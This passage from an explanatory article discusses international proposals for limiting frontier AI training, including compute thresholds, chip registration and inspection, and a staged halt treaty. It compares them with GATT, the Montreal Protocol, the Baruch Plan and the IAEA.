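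The test results may not settle the argument either. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests can't certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. Two governments could therefore read the same result differently, especially if one of them would lose its lead in a pause. Righetti proposes designing tests in advance that would persuade doubters, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon.

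Governments would also have to agree on the threshold. The proposals in the review range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a factor of 10,000. Some researchers would revise the threshold once a year, and others every couple of months.

### A halt built up in stages

Scher and colleagues propose a draft treaty that would lead in stages to the worldwide halt described earlier. The process depends on leaders coming to believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build, so its trigger is political rather than technical. The United States and China would form an executive council, which could later add other powerful states, and would bring as many countries as possible into the agreement. The training limits could change during negotiations or afterwards.

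Whatever timetable governments chose, some steps would have to come before others:

1. Governments find the existing AI chips, using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They also track new chips as factories make them.
2. Owners move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors check whether they are running existing models or training new ones.
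3. Governments enforce limits on training, because they can now tell whether others are obeying.

The early steps would be useful even if governments never agreed to a halt. Under the conditional treaty, for example, governments would also need to know who was training models above the threshold.

However, a register of chips would show each country where its rival's most valuable data centres were, which would be useful in a war. A government could collect that information and then refuse to take the next step. Going slowly is also risky because chips would keep spreading. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the two countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years.

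Enforcement would be hardest within the council. Scher and colleagues would allow sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt a forbidden project. The two founders could use these measures against a weaker country, but neither could safely use them against the other.

### Trade rules that were provisional for 47 years

In 1947, 23 countries negotiated lower tariffs and common trade rules in Geneva. They expected a new International Trade Organization to take over the rules, but didn't want to wait for it. Eight of them began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) provisionally on 1 January 1948, and the rest soon followed. The US Congress never approved the organisation, and President Truman's administration gave up on it in 1950. For decades, the staff who ran GATT still formally belonged to the commission created to prepare for the new organisation.

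The stopgap worked fairly well anyway. Over eight rounds of talks, the main members cut their average tariffs from perhaps 20% or more to under 5%. But its provisional form let members keep older laws that broke many of the rules, and let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this arrangement in 1995. Its rulings take effect unless every member, including the winning party, agrees to reject them. Although the WTO is a permanent organisation with binding rulings, it still depends on the consent of its most powerful member. The United States has blocked appointments to its appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

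GATT is an encouraging precedent for common testing standards. Exporters in every member country wanted access to foreign markets, so they defended the rules at home, and AI developers might likewise prefer one test that many countries accept. GATT is a much weaker precedent for limits on training. An exporter notices a new tariff at once, and its government can respond with a tariff of its own. A government might discover a secret training run too late, and responding with its own training run would mean joining a race.

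### From the ozone convention to binding limits

In March 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The convention required research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs, because the delegates couldn't agree on any. But they asked the UN Environment Programme to continue the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

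In May 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required members to cut their use of CFCs by half by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, which binds even those who vote against. This is rare, because states are usually bound only by rules they have accepted. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and set up a fund to help poorer members. Every member of the UN has joined.

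Parts of the Montreal Protocol's history fit frontier AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986, when it risked facing stricter rules at home than its foreign competitors did. Macron's idea of tying market access to safety principles resembles the protocol's trade rules.

But CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and the company could develop substitutes. Frontier AI is most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and it has military uses. The United States also led the campaign for ozone limits, while Trump opposes global rules for AI. The protocol came 30 months after the convention, which was fast for diplomacy but would be slow compared with recent progress in AI.

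### The Baruch Plan and the atomic energy agency

In June 1946, while Congress was still debating the Atomic Energy Act, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for atomic energy to the UN. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from mines to processing plants, and would inspect member countries. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

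The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, banning the bombs first and setting up controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspectors while only its rival had the bomb, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check on the other side. Soviet leaders also refused to give up their veto. Ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

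The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957 with limited powers. It helped countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and at first inspected only the material and equipment they submitted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had hidden a weapons programme from the inspectors, and the agency then developed stronger inspection rules. The agency gained its powers in stages, and the process took about forty years.

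The argument over who should move first could easily return with AI. The United States might insist on inspections before it eased its chip controls, while China might want the chips before it let inspectors in. If both countries took small steps at the same time, each would be less exposed than under either order proposed in 1946. AI chips are a little like enriched uranium, because few factories can make the best ones. Inspectors can count chips and watch how their owners use them, but they can't count the copies of a model that someone has stolen or downloaded.

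Countries accepted the atomic energy agency partly because it offered them something in return. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack computing power, and governments could offer access to them in exchange for inspections. That might attract many countries, but it wouldn't give the United States or China much reason to join. The atomic energy agency could do useful work without controlling the superpowers' weapons, since its main task was to stop other countries from building their own. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss nearly all the companies it was supposed to inspect.
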